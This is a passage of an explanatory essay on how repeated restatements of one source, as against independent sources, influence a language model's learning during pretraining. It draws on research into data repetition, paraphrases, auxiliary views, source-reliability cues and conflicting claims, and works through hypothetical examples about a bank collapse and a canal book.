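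This is compatible with the limit on effective sample size, because the four-hundredth restatement barely changes the direction in which training pushes the model, but still makes the total push larger.

Suppose an essay blames a bank's collapse on its reckless chairman, and a corpus contains 400 restatements of that essay and 40 independent studies, based on the bank's own records, that blame the regulator. The restatements make up 91% of the 440 documents but come from only one of 41 sources, or about 2.4%.

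All 440 texts agree on many facts, such as the date of the collapse, and they all push the model towards the same answers on these. They disagree about who was to blame. If each text pushes the model towards its own answer with strength f, the 400 restatements push with a total strength of 400f towards blaming the chairman, and the 40 studies push with 40f towards blaming the regulator, a ratio of 10 to 1. If every source counted once, the ratio would be 1 to 40. Repetition has therefore multiplied the essay's relative weight by 400, the number of restatements. A developer could cancel this by giving each restatement 1/400 of the normal weight.

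The independent studies would have even less combined influence if they disagreed with one another. If they proposed 40 different causes whose pushes were at right angles, their combined push would have a length of only √40 × f, or about 6.3f, and the ratio would be about 63 to 1. This disadvantage could be common, because independent researchers are more likely than people restating one essay to reach varied conclusions.

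Some restatements also argue against their source. If 100 of the 400 were reviews that pushed against the verdict on the chairman, the net push towards that verdict would fall from 400f to 200f. But all 400 would still push the model towards treating the chairman's conduct as the main issue.

### What the calculation assumes

The sums above treat the weights as fixed across all 440 texts. In real training the weights change, and texts that the model already predicts well change them less. For this reason, *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) argues that the usual intuition that gradients reinforce one another holds only at the very beginning of training. Once a network classifies the ordinary examples correctly, a small set of difficult ones strongly influences the total gradient.

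In the bank example, the 40 studies would become the difficult texts. As the model learned to predict that the chairman was to blame, each restatement would change it less and each study would change it more. For a single sentence with two possible endings, the combined effects of the restatements and the studies would cancel out when the model gave the chairman a probability of 91%, by the same calculation as for the canal book. A larger network could also learn to predict the studies from other clues, such as citations of the bank's ledgers, and still predict the chairman wherever those clues were missing.

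Length matters too, because the loss is usually averaged over tokens rather than documents. If the restatements had 800 words each and the studies had 8,000, each side would have 320,000 words, and the ten-to-one advantage could disappear. Any remaining advantage would depend on how many words on each side were about who was to blame.

The derivation also assumes that the surface parts are unrelated, but the results on answer formats cast doubt on this. If 300 of the restatements are book reviews, they share a format as well as a thesis, and both will accumulate. Training could then tie the framing to the format, so that the model blames the chairman when writing a review but not when answering a question.

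Finally, developers seldom add up raw gradients. Optimizers such as AdamW scale each weight's step using recent gradients, so a gradient ten times larger may not move a weight ten times as far. The 10 to 1 ratio is therefore a starting point for an experiment and doesn't predict how often a trained model would blame the chairman.

A measure of redundancy for the whole corpus could easily miss this kind of imbalance. Kazdan and colleagues propose a way to estimate K_eff from nearest neighbours. Let q be the share of documents in a sample of N that have at least one partner with the same meaning. The estimate is:

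K_eff ≈ (N − 1) / −ln(1 − q)

Suppose a researcher applies this shortcut to the 440 texts about the bank and correctly finds that the 400 restatements have partners, while the 40 studies, treated as 40 different meanings, have none. Then q is 0.91 and the estimate is about 183. The actual K_eff, calculated from the sum of squared shares, is about 1.2. The shortcut is based on whether a document has any partner, so it makes little difference whether the document has one partner or 399. Kazdan and colleagues warn that the approximation can be poor when a few meanings are very common, as happens with a heavily reviewed book.

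### What repeated text costs a model

Experiments on repetition mostly measure how well a model predicts ordinary text it hasn't seen. Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million, so documents from the smaller pools were repeated many times. For comparison, they trained models of the same sizes with almost no repeats. The smaller models did about as well as expected even with small pools, but the harm from repetition rose rapidly for the larger ones. A developer who tested a dataset only on small models would therefore underestimate the harm to a large one.

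The researchers fitted the fractional increase in loss with this formula:

increase in loss ≈ a × C^β × K^(−γ)

C is the computation spent on training, K is the number of unique documents in the pool, and a, β and γ are fitted constants. The fitted γ was close to 1, so halving the pool roughly doubled the penalty. The formula's predictions were off by about 0.8% on average, and by 0.9% when the researchers estimated K from nearest neighbours instead of using the true number. This was a favourable test of the estimate, because every document in a pool was equally likely to be sampled.

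The experiment used exact repeats, which have identical gradients at any given set of weights, whether the model is weak or strong. Its results therefore don't show that larger models are harmed more because they recognise meaning better. The larger models also trained on more text, so they went through the same pool more often. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) gives another reason to expect more harm at scale. It found that the harm from repeating data grows faster than the number of repetitions, and more steeply for larger models and smaller sets of unique text, which it attributes to overfitting.

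Whether repetition does harm also depends on how much of the data repeats. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) studied training on a whole corpus several times. Up to four passes worked almost as well as new data, but by 40 passes further repetition no longer helped.

In 2022, Danny Hernandez and colleagues studied a different case, in which only a small part of the data repeats. They found that the loss on new text was worst at an intermediate number of repeats. Chudnovsky and colleagues updated this work in June 2026 with models of 34 million to 344 million parameters. In each run with repetition, 90% of the training tokens came from documents that appeared once. The other 10% came from a smaller pool of repeated documents. The researchers varied the pool's size and the number of repeats while keeping the total the same.

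The worst results again came in the middle. At the worst setting for each combination of model size and training length, the loss was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition, with a median of 3.1%. These increases are larger than they look because lowering the loss takes much more computation. At its worst setting, the 344-million-parameter model did only as well as a model trained without repetition on 67% of the computation, so about a third of the computation was wasted. For the 34-million-parameter model, the waste was 19%.

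The most harmful combination of repeats and pool size changed with model size, from about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens in the smallest model to about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens in the largest. Chudnovsky and colleagues trained only one model at each setting, so the exact points of greatest harm are uncertain, but the same general pattern appeared at every model size.

The researchers reproduced the pattern in a simple linear regression that is given only some of the features that determine the answer. The regression fits chance correlations between the visible and hidden features as if they were real patterns. In r separate examples, these correlations vary and partly cancel, so their contribution to the variance grows with r. In r copies of one example, they are identical, so their contribution grows with r². Taking square roots gives the same contrast as between √m and m. Copies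 do less harm when there are few repeats, because they have little extra weight, or when a tiny pool is repeated very many times, because the regression can fit it without much damage elsewhere. The harm is greatest when the pool has a lot of weight but is too large to fit in this way.

By analogy, a reader of 400 restatements might mistake the essay writer's personal choices for general features of bank failures. At 1,000 tokens each, the restatements would total 400,000 tokens, or 0.00004% of a trillion-token corpus, compared with 10% in these experiments. That is far too little to affect a model's overall loss, but the model could still become heavily biased on this subject.

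### Rewordings compared with exact repeats

Studies that trained models on machine-written paraphrases give some idea of how similar the effects of rewording and exact repetition are. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, the benefit of adding more text levelled off for both. Their fitted formula implies that, at a fixed ratio of original tokens to parameters, doubling model size lowers the maximum benefit from paraphrases by about 59% and from exact repeats by about 25%.

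The faster drop for paraphrases is what we would expect if larger models increasingly treated them as the same content. But redundancy can't explain why paraphrases were worth less than exact repeats in the larger models, so information lost in rewriting probably contributed too.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* found that adding paraphrases to the training data improved models more than repetition alone could. The researchers trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss they reached by tuning the number of passes was 3.55. They then had a model with 8 billion parameters rephrase every document up to 32 times. Adding the rephrasings lowered the loss to 3.41, which they estimate would otherwise have required 1.48 times as much original text.

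The improvement levelled off at around 32 rephrasings per document. By then, the rephrasings contained about 18 times as many tokens as the original corpus, but helped only about as much as new text half the size of that corpus. They were more useful than exact repeats, but far less useful than independent documents. Some of the benefit may have come from knowledge that the larger model added, although the developers argue that this doesn't explain all of it.

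The gain was 1.48 times when the rephrasings were shuffled, and 1.64 times when the developers joined all the versions of a document into one long text with the original at the end. Reviews of a book are normally scattered through a web corpus, so the shuffled figure is the closer comparison. Both figures measure how well a model predicts web text in general, so they don't show how strongly 32 versions of an opinionated document would push it towards that opinion.

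## How restatements teach a model what a source says

Restatements can help a model both recite a source's wording and use its content. In the experiment closest to normal pretraining, paraphrases were about as effective as exact copies at teaching a model facts, and texts that explained the same material in a new way were considerably more effective. A restatement can therefore add more to a model's knowledge of a source than to its verbatim memory of it. However, these studies tested only how well models learn facts, so they don't show whether restatements also teach a source's framing.

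### Reciting a fact and using it

Suppose a training corpus repeats the sentence "The canal's chief engineer was Thomas Reed". A model that has memorized it will complete "The canal's chief engineer was" with the right name. But it may still fail to answer "Who designed the canal?" or "What did Thomas Reed do for a living?", which require it to use the fact in a new context.

Researchers separate the two abilities by training a model on facts that are invented or too recent to have appeared in its earlier training data. They then test the model with wordings that weren't in the training text. Some tests are questions, and others are reworded sentences with the ending removed. The hardest tests require the model to combine facts from different parts of a text.

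### Varied wording makes facts usable

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. A program generated a biography of each person with one sentence per fact, each based on one of about 50 templates. The researchers trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half, whose biographies had also been in the training data.

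With one biography per person, a model with 124 million parameters memorized the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the person's name. A model more than five times larger did no better after 1,350 passes over the data. Adding varied biographies of the same people made a great difference:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
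|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same wording but different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from the model's internal state at several points in a biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, the classifier could barely predict a person's employer until the word just before the employer's name. The model seemed to have linked the employer to details such as the person's birthday and degree, which a question giving only the person's name doesn't supply. In the model trained on five reworded and reordered versions of each biography, the classifier could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had mentioned any of them, because the model had connected the facts directly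 to the name.

By analogy, a model trained on many copies of the canal book might recite its verdict on the engineers but fail to use it. Reviewers state that verdict in different words and at different points in their reviews, which could lead the model to associate it with the canal itself.

Two further results suggest that a source without restatements is at less of a disadvantage than the 9.7% figure implies. When the researchers mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the pretraining data, as real corpora often do with other subjects, accuracy on the other half rose to 86.6%, even with one biography per person. The researchers also added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. General text from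 Wikipedia and books did not have this effect when it replaced the celebrity biographies, so the similar form of the biographies mattered. Heavy coverage of the canal book might likewise help a model use the content of the thirty dissenting articles if they resembled the reviews in form.

### Gains and losses during pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found much less benefit from paraphrases. They resumed pretraining early OLMo models from saved copies and added 120 invented Wikipedia-style passages, such as one about the fortieth government of Mars. Forty passages appeared once, 40 appeared ten times in identical form, and 40 appeared ten times in varying paraphrases. The repetitions were 100 training steps apart, with ordinary text in between.

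For each passage, the researchers prepared 15 test sentences. Five came straight from the passage, five were rewordings, and five required the model to combine several facts. The researchers then measured the log probability the model assigned to each sentence's correct ending. A rise of about 0.7 in log probability means that the probability has doubled.

The log probability rose after each exposure and then fell until the next one. The first exposure produced the largest rise, and the second through tenth each produced a smaller rise of about the same size. This held for both copies and paraphrases. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion, but training on more ordinary text beforehand did not increase the gains.

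Copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases on all three kinds of sentence, even the reworded ones. But the larger model lost its gains from copies faster than its gains from paraphrases in seven of nine comparisons. About a thousand steps after the last exposure, the overall gains from copies and paraphrases were similar.

Forgetting followed a simple rule, in which t₁ and t₂ are numbers of steps after the peak that followed the last exposure:

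fall in the share of the gain that remains ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

A model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens lost 25% of its original gain on sentences taken straight from a repeated passage between steps 10 and 100, and another 25% between steps 100 and 1,000. For paraphrased passages, it lost 21% over each interval.

Extending these lines gives an estimate of when the whole gain would disappear. For the larger model, the estimates ranged from about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens of further training, depending on the test and the stage of pretraining. If a fact recurs at longer intervals than this, the gains from seeing it might never accumulate, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call this limit the learnability threshold. They caution that the true threshold may differ from these estimates and probably varies between facts, for example because a corpus contains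 more related facts about some subjects than others.

A threshold of this kind could give the canal book even more than its share of influence. If the 301 texts in its cluster were spread evenly over a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, they would be about 50 billion tokens apart, which is close enough for all 18 estimates. The thirty dissenting articles would be 500 billion tokens apart, which is too far according to 14 of them. The model might then keep accumulating the engineering story but lose most of what it learned about the financing before the next dissenting article. This calculation is rough, because each article probably states its thesis several times and other texts about the canal may reinforce parts of it.

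### The same content from another angle

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares paraphrases with what it calls *auxiliary views*. A paraphrase rewords one explanation, while an auxiliary view conveys the same knowledge in a different form or context. The paper's example of auxiliary views is the many tutorials, blog posts and forum answers that followed the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

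One example uses a source paper about direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. A blog post presents the method as a shortcut that avoids a separate stage of training. On a question-and-answer page, a student asks why a hard-to-calculate term drops out of the equations, and the reply explains the algebra. A textbook passage explains that only differences between scores matter, so the term isn't needed. All three convey part of the paper's content without following its order or wording.

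The researchers chose 36 documents newer than the OLMo 2 models' training data: 12 computer science papers, 12 US court opinions and 12 medical case reports. Language models wrote the paraphrases and auxiliary views. The researchers continued training models with 1 to 32 billion parameters for 100 steps, including text about the documents in every step. They kept the total amount of this text the same across conditions, so adding auxiliary views meant repeating the original documents fewer times.

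One run closely followed the normal pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model, with its original data stream and learning-rate schedule. The batch size, which is the number of text sequences the model processes before each change to its weights, was 1,024. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, some about facts that the documents state and others about conclusions that a reader would have to infer:

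| Text about the documents | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Replacing most of the copies with paraphrases made almost no difference, but replacing all of them with auxiliary views raised the gain on stated facts from 2.9 points to 8.0 and the gain on inferences from 0.8 to 9.6.

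On a test closer to recitation, in which the model had to complete sentences about stated facts, training on auxiliary views alone instead produced a smaller gain than training on the originals. The correct endings were often phrases from the original documents, which the model had never seen in this condition, so it had learned less of their wording even though it had learned more of their content.

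The exact phrases that the factual tests required appeared at least once in the originals in 70% of cases, in the paraphrases in 60%, and in the auxiliary views in only 33%, so the auxiliary views didn't simply supply the answers.

Auxiliary views gave the 1-billion-parameter model little advantage, but they helped the 7-billion-parameter model, and the benefit grew with model size up to 32 billion parameters. Adding them also improved multiple-choice accuracy in five models from other families or generations, with gains of 1.2 to 3.3 points on stated facts compared with paraphrases alone.

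The texts didn't have to come from a strong model. All eleven versions of the writing model that the researchers tried produced auxiliary views that taught stated facts better than paraphrases did. The most effective views came from the model with the least prior knowledge of the subjects. A web page that a weak chatbot wrote from the canal book might therefore teach another model about the book as well as an expert's commentary would.

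A small test with human-written auxiliary views gave similar results, and the benefits grew with model size. But the test covered only two documents, and Lee, Huang and colleagues call it suggestive. The main experiments also packed text about 36 documents into 100 steps, whereas reviews of one book would be scattered through a much longer training run.

### Why the earlier studies disagreed

Allen-Zhu and Li found that rewording helped a great deal, but Chang's team found no lasting advantage. Lee, Huang and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to batch size, an explanation they tested with six documents and several batch sizes.

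At a batch size of 64, repeating the original documents improved the 7-billion-parameter model's inferences for about 20 exposures. Performance then fell sharply because the model was overfitting, or fitting the exact training text at the expense of more general learning. Adding nine paraphrases of each document extended the improvement to about 40 exposures. Paraphrases helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters and slightly harmed the smallest one.

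A larger batch contains more ordinary text alongside each exposure, which seems to prevent the same collapse. At a batch size of 256, the originals alone taught inferences nearly as well as paraphrases, and they taught stated facts slightly better in the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. At 1,024, paraphrases had no consistent advantage for inferences or stated facts.

The two earlier studies were at opposite ends of this range. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of about 49,000 tokens (96 sequences of 512 tokens). Chang's team used batches about 85 times as large, with about 4.2 million tokens (2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens).

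Batch size probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Allen-Zhu and Li saw large gains from rewording in a model with only 124 million parameters. Chang's team found none in a model eight times larger, even with batches of just 128 sequences, and that model forgot paraphrases about as fast as copies. The number of exposures may explain part of the disagreement. Allen-Zhu and Li's model trained only on biographies and went through them hundreds of times, while Chang's models saw each repeated passage only ten times. If repetition starts to do harm after about 20 exposures, ten would be too few to show it at any batch size.

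Developers usually pretrain large models with very large batches, so results from large batches better indicate what happens to a book's cluster. Those results suggest that a close paraphrase adds about as much factual knowledge as another exact copy. However, a paraphrase added only an eighth to a third as much verbatim memory as a copy did.

### Variety and size

Most reviews and commentaries seem closer to auxiliary views than to paraphrases. A reviewer may compare the canal book with other histories, apply its argument to a modern dam, or explain it to readers new to canals. A study guide turns the book into questions and answers. If such texts work like auxiliary views, fifty varied ones might teach a model the book's claims better than three hundred close paraphrases, and a cluster's variety might matter more than its size. Nobody has tested this with real reviews.

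Experiments with machine-written study material also favour variety. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 obscure questions. They compared several ways to present the articles, with about 4 billion words of each kind of generated text:

| Training text | Correct answers |
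|---|---|
| The articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Varied study methods | 63.3% to 66.3% |

For the last row, a model chose several ways to study each article, such as drawing analogies or linking its facts to others, and wrote a new text using each method. Additional paraphrases soon stopped helping, probably because a model can find only so many ways to reword one article. A check of 100 questions found most of the answers in every kind of generated text, so missing information doesn't explain the differences. Lin and colleagues suggest that the study texts were more effective because they were more diverse. Similarly, *BeyondWeb* reports that rewriting a pretraining corpus in a single way stopped helping sooner than rewriting it in several ways.

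But a mixture of genres can be less varied than it looks. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, tested three ways to generate documents from a set of stories and articles. The gains from each levelled off as they added more text, and combining all three was barely better than the best one alone. Combining documents with questions and answers helped much more. Some of this benefit remained when the questions were about unrelated medical records, so part of it came from practice in recalling and explaining answers. A canal cluster of reviews, essays and blog posts might therefore offer less useful variety than a smaller one that includes quizzes.

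The amount of text also matters. When Lee, Huang and colleagues tested different models for writing auxiliary views, the total length of the views correlated with how well the trained model learned from them (a correlation of 0.68), although each training run used the same number of tokens. Longer sets needed less repetition to reach that number, so the effects of length and variety are hard to separate.

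Texts outside the cluster can also help a model learn a source. Lee, Huang and colleagues, whose sources were papers and court opinions, added either the works those sources cited or textbook chapters on the necessary background. These additions helped nearly as much as the same amount of extra paraphrase. A manual on canal locks could therefore make the canal book's argument easier for a model to learn, even if the manual never mentions the book.

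### From facts to framing

None of these studies tests whether restatements make a model adopt a source's framing. The biographies and the fortieth government of Mars are invented, so there are no competing accounts of them.

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) used 265 articles and short books with multiple-choice questions, some of which ask what the author thinks about a subject. One language model listed the people, places and ideas in each source and wrote new texts about how they were related. The researchers then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 455 million tokens of these texts. Its accuracy on the questions kept rising as they added more, whereas simple rephrasing soon brought little improvement. The training improved accuracy by 80% as much as having the sources available while answering would have.

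However, the questions named the article and its author. Many of the tests by Lee, Huang and colleagues also name the document. To pass such a test on the canal book, a model would need to know that the book blames the engineers. It might still blame the financing, or give both explanations, when someone asks why the canal failed. A test of framing would have to leave the book's title out of the questions and include the rival account in the training data. Experiments that plant false claims in generated documents come closer to this, because those claims compete with what the model has already learned.

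## How a model settles between rival accounts

A careful reader who finds two rival accounts asks how many people investigated the matter independently. Reviews based only on the book they review add no evidence beyond it, according to Goldman's argument. Pretraining has no step that discounts such reviews. Models can learn rough cues about which sources to rely on, but in most experiments so far, repetition strengthened a consistent claim whether or not the repeated texts were independent.

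### What dependent witnesses are worth

Suppose m witnesses each estimate the height of a flood. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two witnesses have a correlation of r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the witnesses' average is then:

σ²(1 + (m − 1)r) / m

The average of k independent witnesses has a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal shows how many independent witnesses the group is worth:

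k = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For the 400 restatements of the essay about the bank's chairman, an r of 0.8 makes the denominator 1 + 399 × 0.8, or 320.2. The 400 texts therefore count as 400/320.2, or about 1.25 independent ones. Other values of r give these results:

| Correlation r | What 400 texts are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.01 removes four-fifths of the value. For any r above 0, the total can't exceed 1/r, so another thousand restatements with a correlation of 0.8 would add almost nothing. The formula has the same form as Kazdan and colleagues' effective sample size for a corpus with a single meaning, except that r here describes the correlation between mistakes rather than gradients.

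Nobody can measure r for a verdict such as "the chairman was to blame", so a reader has to estimate it. A reviewer who checked the essay against the bank's records would be less correlated with it than one who only summarised it. Independent researchers can share errors too. If the forty studies that blame the regulator all relied on the same incomplete ledgers and had an r of 0.1, they would count as about eight independent studies.

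People often fail to apply this discount. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) reported four experiments in which readers were equally confident in a conclusion whether the articles supporting it all relied on one primary source or relied on different ones. This was true even of readers who had just said that independent sources were more believable. Human writing therefore probably contains few good examples of the discount for a model to imitate.

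### Why the training loss has no discount

The pretraining loss gives every token the same weight, regardless of its source. To apply the discount, the training program would have to multiply the loss from each restatement by 1/(1 + (m − 1)r), which is about 1/320 in the example. This would require labels showing which texts belong to which cluster, and corpora seldom include them.

A model also lowers its loss by predicting what people wrote, even where that differs from what happened. It could therefore have information that favours the regulator and still minimise its loss by usually naming the chairman.

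A model might still learn indirectly to discount some documents, if knowing which ones to rely on helped it predict others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about famous people. They replaced most of the names with random strings of letters, so a question might ask what "xyz" did for a living. Separate definitions linked the strings to the people. Half of the definitions began with one made-up tag and always agreed with the answers to the training questions, while the other half began with a different tag and never agreed.

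In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions, each with one of the two tags, but no questions. The model then answered questions about the new strings better when the definition had the reliable tag. It had learned to absorb more from one source than from another, although the training method wasn't designed to teach this.

The effect was small. It became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models, which suggests that current models could show more of it. But it was also stronger with small batches, and developers pretrain with very large ones. When the researchers asked the model directly whom a string stood for, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag, which is hard to explain.

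### Cues that can mislead

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for preferences that models already have from pretraining. They invented 1,000 people, wrote two conflicting sets of details about each, and presented each set in a different style, with five texts per version. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on all the texts, they measured how often it gave the higher probability to each version, where 50% means no preference.

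| Styles of the two versions | Share of tests favouring the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't just matching their style. In the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

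These preferences would probably reduce the influence of a careless forum post about the canal book. They would do little to favor the dissenting historians' journal articles over the book's newspaper reviews, because the model showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports.

Li and colleagues suggest that models favour text with features that usually accompany agreement with the rest of the data. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers that gave conflicting details about the same people. For some of these people, they added texts attributed to no newspaper, most of which supported the first group. Even for people without added texts, the model favoured the first group's version, because that group had agreed with the majority elsewhere. When the added texts supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference.

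If a model learns to rely on the kinds of text that best predict the rest of its corpus, it will tend to favor restatements, because they agree with one another. If book reviews often repeat claims that appear in hundreds of other reviews, for example, a model could learn that reviews are a good guide to the rest of the corpus. Original research often reports something that no other text contains, so the model might learn to rely on it less. A careful reader gives restatements less weight than independent texts, but a model would learn to do this only if independent texts predicted the rest of the corpus better, and a large cluster of derivative texts makes that less likely.

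### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Language models often give the correct answer even when their training data contains errors. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours correct answers when correct and incorrect ones are equally common. He trained models from scratch on problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and calculus. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one.

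Some models trained on random errors, which could not be predicted from the problem. Others trained on errors made by consistently applying a single false rule to each type of problem, so the wrong answers were as predictable as the correct ones.

Krestnikov measured the preference for correct answers with this share:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong answers)

The wrong answers in the sum are all those the error-generating program could have produced for the problem. Because each problem appeared once with each kind of solution, a model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score exactly 50%.

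Most earlier studies compared the correct answer with only one wrong answer at a time, which exaggerates the model's preference for the correct one. Suppose the training data gives the correct answer to a problem half the time, and otherwise gives one of twelve equally common wrong answers that the model can't predict. A model that only matches these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer about 4%. The correct answer is then twelve times as likely as any one wrong answer, even though the model will be wrong half the time.

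Krestnikov found that the model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct answer 59.0% of the probability when he counted all possible random errors, and 77.6% when he counted only the error in the training data. By the most common pairwise measure, the correct answer won 87.4% of comparisons. The second and third measures, which are narrower, overstated the correct answer's advantage above 50% by factors of about three and four.

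The number of possible errors can easily distort the pairwise score. In another experiment, replacing one false rule with two raised the smallest model's score from 47% to 79%, but the model was no more accurate. The share of probability it gave to correct answers stayed at about 48%, and it divided the rest among more wrong answers.

The next table gives the share for correct answers by model size. Krestnikov tested the models with up to 86 million parameters on their training problems, and the larger ones on new problems from a different set.

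| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% |

A model with 3.5 million parameters spread much of its probability over wrong answers even when it trained on a similar set of problems with no errors, so the smallest models' low scores on random errors don't show that they preferred mistakes. The smaller models scored slightly below 50% for one false rule mostly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to have higher probability.

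In models with 86 million parameters or more, correct answers had a modest advantage over random errors but none over a consistent false rule. This advantage persisted when random errors were more common. With four random errors for each correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 36% of the probability, compared with 20% if it had matched the frequencies.

One consistent false rule, tested in a separate experiment, was an exception. It added a fixed number to the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct. The correct answer had 55.6% of the probability in the 86-million-parameter model and more than 50% at every size. Consistency alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model resists an error, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the exception.

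When the rule used a digit visible in the problem to pick one of ten possible errors, which made the error predictable, the share for correct answers fell to between 43% and 45% in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still received 65.1% of the probability when compared directly with the error the rule picked. The model may have moved towards the false rule or only become less certain of the right answer.

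When a consistent false rule was more common than the correct method, the model usually favored the false answer over the correct one. It did so on 72% of problems when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and on 90% when 80% did. These figures count problems and don't show how much probability the model gave the false answer. The pairwise measure is fair here because the rule produced only one wrong answer to each problem.

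The canal reviewers all give the same cause, so their explanation resembles a consistent rule that a model can learn to predict. The thirty historians who blame the financing also agree with one another, so the experiments suggest that the model's choice between the two accounts would depend largely on how often each appears. If each historian had blamed something different, their combined effect on the weights would be weaker. Their texts would also be more like random errors, and might lose further influence to the reviews for that reason.

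The comparison with arithmetic is limited because correct arithmetic follows rules that a model can apply to every problem, while the cause of one canal's failure may help it predict little else. Krestnikov also changed names in Wikipedia paragraphs using one fixed list of substitutions, such as replacing every mention of France with Japan, and found no preference for the true version. But his models were far smaller than current ones, and he makes no claim about production systems.

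### When the conflicting texts are in the prompt

A user can also put rival accounts into a prompt, the text that a model reads before answering. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used such prompts to test whether models prefer some kinds of source and whether repetition changes those preferences. They gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or thing. One table might give a woman's nationality as Canadian and the other as Danish, and the model had to choose one.

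The researchers measured how the probability of each answer changed when they added the name of an invented source to each table. They used 7,440 pairs and presented each in both orders, because models often favour the first or second option regardless of its content. All 13 models gave more weight to tables with a source than to those without one. Government agencies ranked first overall, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also preferred newspapers with higher circulation and social media users with more followers.

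The team then set one government table against a claim from social media that appeared more than once. Three versions of the test separated the number of sources from the amount of repeated text:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| One table that named both users | 6.2 points |
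| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

In the first and third versions, every model came to prefer the social media claim. In the second, all of them continued to prefer the government table, even though two users still disagreed with it. Repeating the claim mattered most, and it made little difference whether the second copy came from someone new. Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

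Telling the models to judge the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as when it appeared once. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition in conflicts between government and social media from 33.2 points to 7.2. It also worked for kinds of source that weren't in the training examples. A model can therefore learn to ignore copies, at least if a developer can identify them.

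However, we can't use the effect of repetition in prompts to estimate how strongly 300 reviews of the canal book would influence a model during pretraining. The model processes all the tables in a prompt at once, its weights don't change, and a word that appears twice gives it two places to copy from. In pretraining, thousands of steps may separate two reviews, and each review changes the weights slightly.

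Even so, the prompt made the dependence unusually easy to notice, since both copies named the same user. A model that had learned to discount dependent sources in general should have done so there. But the test required an immediate choice with no written reasoning, and all the models dated from 2024 or early 2025, so newer models that reason before answering may do better. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that reasoning models were better than others at favouring reliable sources over unreliable ones, though still inconsistent. Some identified a page as fan fiction early in their reasoning but later failed to take this into account.

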